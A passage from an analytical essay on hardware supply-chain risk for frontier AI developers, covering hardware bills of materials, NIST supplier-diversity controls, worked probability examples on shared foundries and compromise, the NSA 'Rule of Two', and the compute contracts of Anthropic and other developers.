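Suppose, as an invented example, that a designer produces 600,000 accelerators in a quarter, each with one processor die and six stacks of memory. If the foundry gets 30 working dies from a wafer, the designer needs 20,000 wafers. It also needs 3.6 million memory stacks, which would be 30% of supply if the world's memory makers produced 12 million. Yield is the weak point in the wafer estimate. With 40 working dies per wafer, the designer would need only 15,000 wafers.

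A developer could use estimates like these to learn which memory and packaging markets its accelerators depend on, and how large a share its vendor takes. The estimates cover a designer's total production, so they can't show which plant made the chips in a particular delivery. Analysts also give less attention to cooling connectors and management controllers, where a developer is most likely to miss a critical supplier.

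### Hardware bills of materials

For those parts, the developer needs information from the vendor, such as a hardware bill of materials, which lists the parts in a product and the companies that made them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a common format for these lists in *A Hardware Bill of Materials (HBOM) Framework for Supply Chain Risk Management* (2023). A working group from government and industry developed the format, with members from companies such as Amazon, Dell, Microsoft and Qualcomm.

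The format handles complicated products by nesting one list inside another. The list for an AI server might name an accelerator board, a management controller and a power supply. A second list would name the accelerators on the board, and a third would name the processor die and memory stacks inside each accelerator. For a chip, the format has separate fields for the company that sells it, the company that manufactures it, the specific factory, the factory's location, and the company that assembles and tests the chip. An entry for an H100 die could give Nvidia as the supplier and TSMC as the manufacturer, along with the plant.

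If the developer had such lists for the servers in each of its three clouds, it could search them for the foundry's name and find it in all three. Similarly, CISA describes how a buyer could search the location fields for Shenzhen when China's zero-COVID policy closed businesses there, and get a list of the affected products.

A bill of materials also stays useful longer than a compliance certificate. CISA says a supplier's statement of compliance is good only for a particular moment, because governments keep changing their lists of restricted companies. DLA Piper reports that in February 2026 the US Department of Defense posted a new version of its list of Chinese military companies, without CXMT and YMTC, and withdrew it within hours. A buyer with a bill of materials can check its hardware against whichever version applies, without having to ask its supplier for a new certificate.

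CISA's format for hardware bills of materials has gaps that matter for AI hardware. It lists the parts in a product and the companies that made them, so it would name TSMC but not ASML, whose machines TSMC uses. It identifies the provider of a component's firmware, but CISA did not offer a method for examining where that firmware came from. The lead-time field gives how long an order takes, which could be far shorter than the time a supplier would need to recover after a fire.

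Inconsistent supplier names are also a problem. CISA notes that the packaging company ASE also appears in records as ASE Technology Holding Co and as Advanced Semiconductor Engineering. A developer that treated these names as separate companies could count one supplier as several. Standard company identifiers help, but not every supplier has one, and small and foreign component makers are especially likely to lack them.

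The lists also go out of date. CISA designed them for the moment of sale and suggests that a buyer might ask for a new one when the product's version changes. If a vendor moved production to another plant but kept the version number, the buyer's list would be wrong. Boyens and colleagues warn that collecting software bills of materials is unlikely to improve an organization's security if it cannot analyze and act on them. The same presumably applies to hardware.

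The framework's main limitation is that it is voluntary. CISA left open what rights customers have to obtain a list, and what contract terms they would need if a supplier refused. A developer that rents its accelerators is in an even weaker position, because the hardware vendor's customer is the cloud company. The list would go to the cloud company, which would have to agree to share it.

### Why suppliers refuse, and why the list needs protection

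Suppliers have commercial reasons to keep this information private. Competitors could use a full parts list to see where a company buys and make those sellers a better offer. With high-bandwidth memory sold out, an accelerator designer is unlikely to want its customers to know which memory makers have promised it supply. Some cloud companies also compete with the developers that rent from them. Google, for example, rents out TPUs and trains its own frontier models.

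Developers can reduce the problem by asking only for the names and locations of factories, not prices or quantities. That would be enough to find a shared foundry. Alternatively, an outside auditor could compare the lists from all three clouds and tell the developer only which factories appear on more than one list. No published rule requires this arrangement, and the clouds would still have to agree to it.

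A large buyer has the best chance of getting a supplier to agree to share this information before it signs the purchase contract. Laws can also help by making suppliers collect the information for other reasons. US law presumes that goods made wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region involve forced labor and bars their import. CISA notes that importers may therefore need to know more than who manufactured a product and where. A supplier that has already traced its parts for customs can share the results with little extra work, if it is willing.

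Attackers would like to steal a good inventory because it shows which companies supply the most important systems and how much damage a failure at each would do. An attacker planning to tamper with hardware could use it to choose a target. In SP 800-53, NIST treats identifying the supply chain as part of such an attack. Frontier developers' work makes them attractive targets, and Boyens and colleagues say that protecting supply chain information matters most for such organizations.

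Some records are much more sensitive than others. It is publicly known that TSMC makes Nvidia's processors, so listing it reveals little. The name of a small firmware company with access to every server could be very valuable to an attacker, especially if the company's security is weaker than the developer's. A developer could let purchasing staff see names and contracts, and restrict the system and criticality fields to a smaller group. If it restricted them too tightly, the engineers choosing parts for the next cluster couldn't use the ratings.

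### What other guidance asks for

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, published in 2024, sets broad goals that organizations can meet in their own way. The goals include knowing one's suppliers, ranking them by criticality, and keeping inventories of the services they provide. Each organization decides which fields to record in its inventory, so an SR-13 inventory would be one way to meet these goals.

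The most specific recent guidance on AI supply chains comes from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), working with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies from six other countries. The current version dates from March 2026, and NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) lists infrastructure and hardware among the five areas it covers. The agencies say organizations need full visibility of their AI supply chains and should identify suppliers, manufacturers, distributors, retailers and subcontractors, which goes well beyond tier one. They don't specify what to record about each company.

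They also ask organizations to keep bills of materials for software and AI systems, but not for hardware. They advise treating hardware like any other technology, with measures such as signed firmware and separate management networks. They suggest giving priority to vendors responsible for critical cybersecurity functions, and by that standard a company that supplies login software might rank above the foundry. This is understandable because the guidance is for many kinds of organizations, most of which will never order a training cluster, but it gives a frontier developer little help with hardware shortages.

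### What developers reveal

None of this guidance requires a developer to publish its inventory, and the risk of helping an attacker is a good reason not to. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether a developer has an excellent inventory or none.

The documents that AI companies publish serve purposes other than identifying critical hardware suppliers. Many companies list their subprocessors, the outside companies that handle customers' data. These can include cloud companies, though one used only for training could be missing. A foundry doesn't handle customers' data, so it has no reason to appear, however critical it is. Announcements of large computing contracts name some suppliers without showing how the developer ranks them. Safety frameworks, in which developers explain how they will manage dangerous capabilities, deal mainly with the models and the security of their weights.

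Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 standard, which includes SR-13. Staff from Amazon and Microsoft, which rent computing capacity to frontier developers, were in the group that designed CISA's parts list. At least some people at these companies therefore know these methods, but that does not show how far any of the companies has applied them to its own AI hardware.

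## What buying from several suppliers protects against

A developer that uses its inventory to trace three cloud companies back to one foundry has found a single point of failure, an element whose loss stops the whole system. The usual advice is to find a second source. In NIST's catalogue, this advice is SR-3(1), Diverse Supply Base, a one-sentence enhancement under which organizations "employ a diverse set of sources" for whichever components and services they choose to name.

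A developer could choose network cables as the component to diversify, comply fully with SR-3(1), and still buy every accelerator from one company. It could also choose accelerators and sign with two resellers of the same chip. SP 800-161, by Boyens and colleagues, makes such workarounds harder. In wording reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Diverse Supply Base*, it emphasizes critical products and asks buyers to look for single points of failure among lower-tier suppliers as well as direct contractors. The SL5 standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, includes SR-3(1) and calls for developers to diversify critical components "where feasible", but it doesn't specify which components are critical.

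### Which government rules require it

Few buyers have to follow SR-3(1). NIST publishes low, moderate and high baselines for systems of increasing importance. All three include the parent control, SR-3, but none includes the enhancement, according to CSF Tools' *SR-3*. FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for US federal agencies, starts from NIST's baselines. FedRAMP's 2026 web page *Supply Chain Risk Management* has entries for SR-3 and for SR-8, which covers agreements to notify customers of a compromise, but none for SR-3(1).

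The Department of Defense appears to go further. It sorts cloud services into impact levels, and levels 5 and 6 can host national security systems, with level 6 reserved for classified ones. A third-party listing, myctrl.tools' *Supply Chain Risk Management*, places SR-3(1) at levels 5 and 6 but not at level 4. This also supports the conclusion that FedRAMP's baselines omit SR-3(1), because the department builds levels 4 to 6 on those baselines and any control in them should appear at level 4 too.

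The official documents are consistent with the listing but don't confirm it. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), the department's rulebook for cloud companies, has a table of controls and settings that go beyond FedRAMP's. The table omits SR-3(1), but DISA warns that it is incomplete. National security systems must also meet baselines from the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), an interagency body, and these baselines are the most likely source of the requirement. CNSS's *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022) assumes that advanced attackers are targeting such systems and may already be inside them. If the requirement comes from the CNSS baselines, a level 5 service that hosts no national security system might be exempt.

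Even at levels 5 and 6, the department doesn't fill in the blank, according to myctrl.tools' *Supply Chain Controls and Processes*, so the cloud company presumably chooses which components to diversify. These rules also cover only services sold to the department, so a frontier developer that rents ordinary commercial capacity from the same company can't rely on them.

### What NIST's reasons assume

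NIST gives three main reasons for a diverse supply base: attackers are less likely to identify and target the supply chain, a single event or compromise does less damage, and replacement parts are more likely to be available. Each reason depends on a condition that may not hold for AI hardware.

The argument about attackers goes back at least to the previous revision of the catalogue, reproduced by STIG Viewer, in which NIST recommended a diverse set of suppliers to limit the harm any one of them could do. If a developer buys equal numbers of network cards from four makers and assigns them to servers at random, an attacker who has corrupted one maker reaches only a quarter of the servers and can't choose which. This is an obstacle if the attacker needs one particular server, but a quarter of them is enough if any server will do.

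Supplier diversity also hides little from attackers when there are only a few well-known suppliers, as with Nvidia and TSMC. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vendor diversification* argues more modestly that diversity should defeat many automated attacks, because less skilled criminals lack the resources to find flaws in several product lines, and should slow sophisticated attackers enough to give defenders more time. However, the state hackers that the SL5 standard is meant to stop could look for flaws in two vendors' products at once.

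The older NIST text also advised buyers to avoid custom configurations, since an attacker can more easily tamper with a product made for one customer. The current discussion of tamper protection notes that customization can make substituted parts easier to detect. A developer that orders accelerators with special security features therefore gets both the added risk and the benefit.

Buying from several suppliers limits damage only if the event hits just one of them and losing part of the supply is much less harmful than losing all of it. It makes replacement easier only if another supplier has spare capacity and sells something the buyer can use. NIST's example of a natural disaster involves developers and logistics companies. If a flood closes one shipping company's warehouse, another company may be able to carry the crates within days. But an accelerator buyer may find that the other vendor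 has sold its output for the year, or that the buyer's software doesn't run on that vendor's chips.

Another enhancement, SR-5(1), handles this better. Its text, reposted in *SR-5 Acquisition Strategies, Tools, and Methods*, calls for several suppliers "throughout the supply chain" and also suggests keeping stockpiles and identifying similar components that could be substituted. A buyer following it would have to consider the foundry as well as the vendor.

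### Two vendors, one foundry

An invented example shows how much the foundry matters. Suppose each accelerator vendor has a 5% chance each year of failing on its own, perhaps because of bankruptcy or a serious design flaw, and each foundry has a 2% chance of stopping. Suppose also that failures are independent and last the whole year.

With one vendor and one foundry, the developer gets chips only if both keep working. The chance of that is 0.95 × 0.98 = 93.1%, so the chance of losing all supply is 6.9%.

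With two vendors that share a foundry, supply ends if the foundry stops, or if the foundry works and both vendors fail. The chance of this is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05² = 2.2%. The second vendor removes about two-thirds of the risk, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from the foundry. A third vendor would lower the total only to about 2.0%, and adding more could not take it below 2%.

With two vendors that each have their own foundry, both chains have to break. The chance is 0.069² = 0.5%.

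A foundry stoppage that disables both vendors is a common-cause failure, a single event that disables several sources the buyer had counted as separate. If the developer had ignored the shared foundry and treated the vendors as independent, it would have estimated its risk at 0.5% instead of the true 2.2%.

These figures give only the chance of losing all supply. If the developer splits its orders evenly between two vendors that share a foundry, there is a 2.2% chance that it loses all its supply and a 9.3% chance that exactly one vendor fails and it loses half. The expected loss is 2.2% + 9.3% ÷ 2 = 6.9% of its orders, the same as with one vendor, because each half of the order still depends on a vendor and the foundry and so has a 6.9% chance of not arriving.

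The expected loss falls if the surviving vendor can take over the other's orders. If it can take all of them, the developer loses chips only when both vendors are out, and the expected loss is 2.2%. If it can take half, the expected loss is about 4.6%.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing everything | Chance of losing anything, if orders cannot move | Expected loss, if orders cannot move | Expected loss, if all orders can move |
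|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vendor, one foundry | 6.9% | 6.9% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| Two vendors, one foundry | 2.2% | 11.6% | 6.9% | 2.2% |
| Two vendors, two foundries | 0.5% | 13.3% | 6.9% | 0.5% |

If a developer can't move orders between suppliers, buying from more of them makes disruptions more frequent but less severe. A developer that could train a somewhat smaller model on half its chips would accept that tradeoff, but one that needs the full order before it can start would be worse off, because its chance of being held up would rise from 6.9% to 11.6%. Being able to move orders therefore matters as much as having a second contract, and the developer has to arrange it in advance by reserving capacity and keeping its software working on both kinds of chip.

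Assuming that suppliers fail independently overstates the benefit of diversity. Suppose there is also a 1% yearly chance of an event that stops both foundries, such as a war or an earthquake in a region where both operate. With two vendors and two foundries, the chance of total loss then rises from 0.5% to about 1.5%, and most of that risk comes from the event the original calculation omitted.

The assumption that failures last a year has the opposite effect. If each failure lasted ten weeks and began at a random time, independent failures at two vendors in the same year would overlap only about a third of the time. A stoppage at a shared foundry would still hit both vendors at once, so common causes would make up an even larger share of the risk.

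### One altered part can be enough

A developer with several suppliers loses its supply only if all of them fail, but one compromised supplier can be enough for a breach. If each supplier independently has a 1% chance of delivering altered hardware, the developer's chance of receiving some is 1% with one supplier, 1 − 0.99² = 1.99% with two, and 4.9% with five.

The objection is especially strong for accelerators. Thiergart and colleagues point out that sensitive data has to be unencrypted while a chip computes with it, so every accelerator that runs a model handles the model's weights in readable form. A developer that runs the same model on two vendors' chips exposes the weights to both. It also has to check two sets of firmware, test two sets of samples, and persuade two vendors to build security features into future chips. NIST warns in SC-29, its control on diverse technologies, that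 the extra complexity could lead to mistakes and unauthorized configurations. If dividing the developer's attention between two suppliers raised each one's chance of compromise from 1% to 1.5%, the chance that at least one was compromised would be about 3%.

The second supplier may also be less secure than the first. If the first has a 1% chance of compromise and the second has 5%, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 6%. A buyer concerned only with theft would do better to choose the more secure supplier and inspect it closely.

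The foundry also counts as a supplier here. If every vendor and every foundry has a 1% chance of being compromised, the earlier arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing all supply | Chance of at least one compromised source |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor, one foundry | 6.9% | 1.99% |
| Two vendors, one foundry | 2.2% | 2.97% |
| Two vendors, two foundries | 0.5% | 3.94% |

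Adding a second vendor and then a second foundry raises the chance of compromise by about one percentage point each time. The second vendor cuts the chance of total supply loss by 4.7 points, and the second foundry cuts it by another 1.8. Ignoring partial losses, the second vendor is worthwhile unless a breach would be nearly five times as bad as a year without new chips. For the second foundry, the threshold is less than two times. These numbers are invented, and a developer would need its own, but the thresholds show that the disagreement is about how bad a breach would be compared with a supply loss. Supply usually comes back, whereas the theft of model weights can't be undone. Someone who thinks theft of a frontier model would be a catastrophe could reasonably refuse a second source that a purchasing manager would want.

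NIST's claim that diversity limits the damage of a compromise is true for some attacks. If an attacker uses a hidden switch to turn off one vendor's chips, the other vendor's chips keep running, as they would in an ordinary failure. Diversity can also limit theft if the developer keeps its secrets apart. Suppose a developer has two models, and each vendor independently has a 1% chance of a compromise that exposes every model on its chips. Moving from one vendor to two, with one model on each, cuts the chance that both models are stolen from 1% to 0.01%, but raises the chance that at least one is stolen from 1% to 1.99%. The expected number of stolen models stays the same. If both models run on both vendors' chips, the expected number nearly doubles.

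The objection has little force for parts that never handle secrets. A second maker of cooling connectors, for example, adds almost no risk of theft. It could still sell connectors that leak, but a developer can test for leaks far more easily than for a hidden circuit in a processor. A second internet provider also adds little risk of theft if it carries only properly encrypted traffic. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends using at least two providers, with separate circuits and isolated backbone networks. This separation also guards against one failure cutting off both providers, which can happen if they depend on the same cables.

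### Two encryptors in a row

Supplier diversity can reduce the chance of theft when an attacker has to get past every supplier's product. For example, in the SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues want at least two network encryptors from different manufacturers on each connection that carries sensitive data between buildings. They take the idea from the NSA's "Rule of Two". This is also the only place where they fill in the blank in SC-29, the control on diverse technologies.

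The inner encryptor, made by one company, encrypts the data, and the outer encryptor, made by another, encrypts the result again before it leaves the building. At the other end, a matching pair removes the layers in reverse order. A spy who taps the cable and knows a flaw that defeats the outer device sees only the output of the inner device, which is still encrypted. If the inner device has the flaw, the outer layer still protects everything it sends. With an independent 1% chance of compromise for each maker, the chance that both layers fail is 0.01%.

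Engineers call this a series arrangement because the data passes through both devices. Accelerators from two vendors normally work in parallel, each doing its own share. The table compares the two arrangements for a pair of devices, each with a 1% chance of compromise and a 5% chance of breaking down. In the parallel case, either device can carry the whole load, and both handle readable secrets.

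| | Parallel | Series |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a secret leaks | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Chance that service stops | 0.25% | 9.75% |

The series arrangement protects secrets but is less reliable, because a breakdown in either device cuts the connection. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question how to arrange backups for encryptors that "fail closed", or block traffic when they break. A developer could install two complete chains, each with the same two makers in the same order. A spy would still have to defeat both makers' devices, and if devices broke down independently, the chance of both chains stopping would be about 1%. A faulty firmware update from one maker could still stop both chains at once.

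The Rule of Two comes from the NSA's Commercial Solutions for Classified program, which lets government agencies protect classified data with commercial products. The NSA's current *CSfC Customer Handbook* describes two nested, independent encryption tunnels for connections between sites. The program originally required the two layers to come from different manufacturers. *Leveraging Secure Commercial Routing Technology to Protect Data-in-motion*, an article by the defense electronics company Curtiss-Wright, reports that the NSA now accepts a single manufacturer if the manufacturer can prove that the two products' code and cryptography are sufficiently independent.

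This change makes sense because the 0.01% figure depends on the products failing independently. Two brands that use the same encryption library could fail together, while two separately written products from one company might not. But a buyer can more easily check that the manufacturers are different, and using different manufacturers also protects against a compromise of one company's management or factory, which may be why the SL5 standard keeps the stricter rule. The standard leaves open whether even several encryptors in series can secure a long-distance connection against a determined state.

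Developers can't easily layer accelerators from different vendors as they can encryptors. An encryptor can work on data that another device has already scrambled, but an accelerator normally needs readable data. A developer could repeat selected calculations on a second vendor's chips and compare the answers, which might reveal sabotage. That would double the cost of those calculations and wouldn't protect against theft, because both sets of chips would handle the readable data.

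Much of the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's advice on using several suppliers concerns products that work in series, such as firewalls and antivirus software. If an attack gets past one company's firewall, another company's detection tool on the laptop behind it may still catch it. The benefits the Centre describes for such layers are plausible, but they don't apply to buying accelerators from two vendors.

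### The argument over software monoculture

In *CyberInsecurity*, the security specialists Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) made a version of this argument about software. They warned that Microsoft's dominance endangered society because most of the world's computers shared the same flaws, and cited an estimate that Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the US in 2002. They argued that worms such as Nimda and Slammer spread quickly because the attackers had to guess very little about the next machine.

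The paper separates redundancy from diversification. Redundancy, such as a backup generator, protects against random faults but does little against an attack that can reach every copy, since all the copies have the same weakness. Diversification means using different kinds of machine so that one weakness doesn't disable them all. In AI hardware, a second cluster of identical accelerators is redundancy. It helps if one building burns down, but a faulty firmware update could disable both clusters. A cluster of another vendor's accelerators would probably survive the update, but it might not protect against a production halt at a foundry that both vendors use.

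Some of the replies were about who had paid for the paper, which the Computer & Communications Industry Association published. A piece posted to the Cryptography mailing list described the association's members as some of Microsoft's fiercest competitors, among them Oracle and Sun Microsystems. The association said that the authors had reached their conclusions independently. The association's interest was a good reason to read the paper skeptically, but it doesn't show that the reasoning was wrong. Udell (2003), in *Monoculture on the Potomac*, agreed that the monoculture was a global security risk, but found both the paper and the press coverage unsatisfactory. Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the security company @stake after the paper came out. Three years later he still held that the risks were the same, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture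 Myopia* (2006).

A more serious difficulty is that Geer and colleagues were mainly concerned with society, and diversity that protects society can make a single company less secure. If half the world's computers ran another operating system, a worm written for Windows would stop only half of them. But a company that ran both systems would have two sets of flaws to fix, and an intruder could get in through either.

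Suppose ten frontier developers all use the same accelerator, which has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor. There is then a 1% chance that all ten are exposed. If five of them switch to another vendor with the same, independent risk, each developer still has a 1% chance of exposure, and the chance that all ten are exposed falls to 0.01%. The industry is more diverse, even though no developer has added a second supplier. But the chance that some developers are exposed rises to 1.99%, so the switch helps only if exposing all ten is much worse than exposing five.

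Geer and colleagues recommend diversification mainly for ordinary computers, which are too numerous to guard individually, rather than for unique and valuable targets, where society can concentrate its defenses. A frontier model's weights are clearly a valuable target, which favors keeping them on a few closely inspected types of hardware. But the accelerators that handle the weights are also the hardware the developer most needs to keep buying, so it also has reason to use a second vendor.

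A developer could get part of both benefits by keeping the second vendor in reserve. It would buy some of that vendor's chips, use them for less sensitive work, and move its most valuable model onto them only if the first vendor failed. With the invented figures, the weights would face the first vendor's 1% risk every year, and the second vendor's only in the 5% of years when the first vendor failed. The total annual risk would be about 1.05%, compared with 1.99% if the model always ran on both. The developer would have to keep its training software ready for hardware that its main model does not normally use, and the reserve would not help if the shared foundry stopped.

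## How frontier developers spread their purchases

Anthropic uses several kinds of accelerator at once. When Anthropic (2026) announced a new agreement with Google and Broadcom in April, it wrote that it trains and runs its Claude models on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs, and that this variety gives customers better performance and "greater resilience". It has since also ordered GPUs from AMD.

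Outsiders know an unusual amount about Anthropic's purchases because the company had to publish a prospectus describing its main contracts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Other developers mostly announce deals in press releases, which can make it hard to tell a plan from a signed contract or running hardware.

### Anthropic's contracts

In October 2025, Anthropic said it planned to use up to one million TPUs through Google's cloud and expected well over a gigawatt of capacity to come online in 2026. Data center capacity is measured by power draw, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The April 2026 agreement added "multiple gigawatts" of newer TPUs from 2027. An investor page, InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*, puts the addition at about 3.5 gigawatts between 2027 and 2031, alongside up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium capacity from Amazon.

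Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains the prospectus, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on October 26. The filing describes the contracts mainly by their dollar value. The table follows the list in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. SpaceXAI is the AI business of SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Nscale and Lambda are smaller cloud companies.

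| Supplier | Accelerator | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | TPU, leased | about $161.2 billion before interest | five-year leases, some from 2026 | only after a default |
| Google | TPU, cloud | at least $114.5 billion | 2026 to 2033 | only if Google breaches the contract |
| Google and other TPU providers | TPU | estimated $125–150 billion | deliveries 2028 to 2031 | not stated |
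| Amazon | Trainium and possibly others | at least $110 billion | 2026 to 2036 | only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia GPU | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Microsoft | Nvidia GPU | at least $44.9 billion | 2026 to 2033 | only after a breach, or for undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Nvidia GPU | up to $44.6 billion | into 2033 | only after a breach or missed targets |
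| Lambda | Nvidia GPU | about $41.3 billion | into 2034 | partly |
| AMD | AMD GPU | more than $20 billion expected | from 2027 | only if AMD breaches the contract |

The table's nine rows cover only four families of accelerator. Using the low end of the estimated range, TPUs account for about 51% of the money, Nvidia GPUs for 32%, Amazon for 14% and AMD for 3%. Economists sometimes measure concentration by squaring each supplier's share, adding the squares and dividing one by the total, which gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would be just as concentrated. By this measure, Anthropic has the equivalent of seven equal suppliers when counted by contract, but 2.6 when counted by accelerator family.

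The number of cloud companies a developer buys from and the number of chip designs it uses measure protection against different events. Microsoft, Nscale, Lambda and SpaceXAI all provide Nvidia GPUs from their own data centers. If Lambda went bankrupt, Anthropic could move that work to one of the others with little new software, if one had room. But if Nvidia released a faulty driver, all four could have the same problem on the same day, and Anthropic would need another kind of accelerator to keep working. An inventory with one row per contract would list the four companies separately, so it also needs a column for the chip design.

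The TPU contracts also give Anthropic two ways to get the same chip. It rents TPUs in Google's cloud and leases TPU equipment directly from Broadcom, which makes Broadcom a tier-one supplier. The leases should help if Google's cloud has an outage or if Anthropic and Google disagree over cloud terms. But Google designs the TPU and leads development of the compiler that translates a model's code for it, so Anthropic presumably needs Google's cooperation either way.

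### How much Anthropic has promised to spend

Published totals for these commitments range from $417 billion to more than $900 billion. The earliest total came from a draft of the prospectus. In a September story that CNA carried as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, Reuters reported that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners over a decade, with about 80% of it non-cancelable or owed regardless of use.

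Anthropic left the total value of its compute contracts blank in its public IPO filing in October, so journalists added up the contracts themselves. The lowest count, in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, was at least $417 billion to rent chips and servers, and cancellable or planned contracts could nearly double that. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion in cloud purchases, or up to $750 billion with chip leases. Tom's Hardware reached $782–807 billion by including the contracts without a fixed price.

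Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, reported purchase commitments and leases of about $895.4 billion, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). A further amendment on November 10 raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The SEC declared the registration effective on November 18, the day Anthropic (2026) priced its shares, so $900.9 billion is the best figure. "Substantially all" of it is for compute and infrastructure, so a little is for other things. It also leaves out another $150–175 billion in deals without fixed dollar commitments, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

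The journalists' totals were too low because much of the spending is outside the contracts they could list. The two entries in the table without fixed prices, AMD and the later TPU deliveries, total at least $145 billion. Without them, the named contracts add up to about $637 billion, about $264 billion less than Anthropic's own total. Google's minimum rose to $121.3 billion in the first amendment, which explains about $7 billion of the gap. Long leases on buildings and power probably explain much of the rest, since the commitments run to 2045 and the last dated contract in the table ends in 2036. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found one such lease in a filing by the data center company TeraWulf, for roughly 401 megawatts in Kentucky over 20 years.

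Most of this capacity does not exist yet. Anthropic records the expense as suppliers make the hardware available, so its compute bill roughly indicates how much hardware it has running. In the quarter to September 2026, that bill was about $9.8 billion, or 58% of its $17.0 billion in revenue. At that rate, Anthropic would take 23 years to spend the $900.9 billion it has committed. The contracts require much faster spending, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

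In the same quarter, the long contracts had still delivered little. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half its compute bill, on compute under short-term commitments, and told investors that this costs significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year deals. A developer can have hundreds of billions of dollars of hardware under contract and still be short of accelerators in the near term.

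### OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

OpenAI has announced plans to use even more chip designs than Anthropic. In autumn 2025 it announced three large deals within a month: at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs, and 10 gigawatts of accelerators that OpenAI would design itself and develop with Broadcom. The companies expected the first hardware from each deal in the second half of 2026. The three deals total at least 26 gigawatts, but AMD's was a signed agreement, while Broadcom's was a term sheet and Nvidia's was a letter of intent tied to a possible investment of up to $100 billion. When OpenAI announced its next funding round in February 2026, Nvidia's investment was $30 billion and OpenAI described 5 gigawatts of Nvidia capacity.

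OpenAI's cloud deals have not always diversified its chip supply. Its November 2025 agreement with Amazon, worth $38 billion over seven years, added a cloud provider but was for Nvidia GPUs, which OpenAI already used at Microsoft and Oracle. In February 2026, the two companies expanded the agreement to include about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, which added a second chip design through Amazon.

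Google has the simplest arrangement. It trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs and buys Nvidia GPUs largely because its cloud customers want them. Because Google owns the TPU design, it doesn't depend on an outside accelerator vendor to train Gemini, but a flaw in one TPU generation could affect its own models and its TPU customers at the same time.

Meta buys Nvidia GPUs and also makes its own chips, called MTIA. In February 2026 it announced a multi-year deal for millions of Nvidia GPUs and, a week later, one for up to 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs, with the first gigawatt planned for the second half of the year. AMD in effect paid part of the cost of becoming a second supplier by giving Meta the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at a nominal price as deliveries proceed, the same number it had offered OpenAI.

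Microsoft develops AI models, sells cloud computing and designs chips. In November 2025 it said it planned to rely more on its own chips, and in January 2026 it introduced its Maia 200 accelerator. Fortune's *Anthropic plows toward an IPO* (2025) describes Microsoft's chips, along with Amazon's and Google's, as a hedge against Nvidia's dominance. The hardware Microsoft rents to Anthropic is still Nvidia GPUs.

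xAI built its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, around Nvidia GPUs. It started with 100,000 of them in 2024 and soon doubled the number. Among these six developers it has relied most visibly on one outside chip vendor. It has also become a major source of capacity for a competitor. SpaceX disclosed a contract with Anthropic in its own share prospectus in May 2026, at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. By October the monthly figure for full delivery, expected in December, had reached about $3.1 billion.

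### What a second platform costs

A model that runs well on Nvidia GPUs needs further engineering work before it runs well on TPUs. Engineers write models in a general framework such as PyTorch or JAX, and a compiler turns the code into instructions for a particular chip. Nvidia, Google and Amazon each have their own software for this step. The most heavily used operations, such as multiplying large tables of numbers, usually run as kernels, small programs that engineers tune by hand for one chip's memory and processing units. A kernel tuned for a GPU is of little use on a TPU. Anthropic said in November 2024 that its engineers write low-level kernels for Trainium and contribute to Amazon's software for the chip. For GPUs, Nvidia or its many other customers have often already done this work.

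Compilers have bugs, and a new platform has had fewer users to find them. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026), Anthropic engineer Tristan Hume recalls a new colleague who got around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch in early 2024, when Anthropic was preparing to use a large Trainium cluster. The compiler was calculating array positions with signed 32-bit integers, which can't hold values above about 2.1 billion, and large models use arrays bigger than that.

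Numerical differences are harder to notice than a program that fails to start. Computers round as they calculate, so the order of operations can change the answer. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 again gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. Two chips that split the same sum differently can therefore disagree without either being faulty. Most differences are harmless, but a developer needs to know which ones matter before it serves a model to customers on both chips.

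Anthropic had to work this out in public. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025), its engineers explained why some users had received worse answers from Claude that August and early September. There were three overlapping faults:

- Anthropic's system sent some requests to servers that it had set up for very long inputs. A change in how it balanced the load made this much worse, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model.
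- A configuration error on TPU servers made some models occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.
- A change to the code that selects the next word exposed a hidden bug in the TPU compiler.

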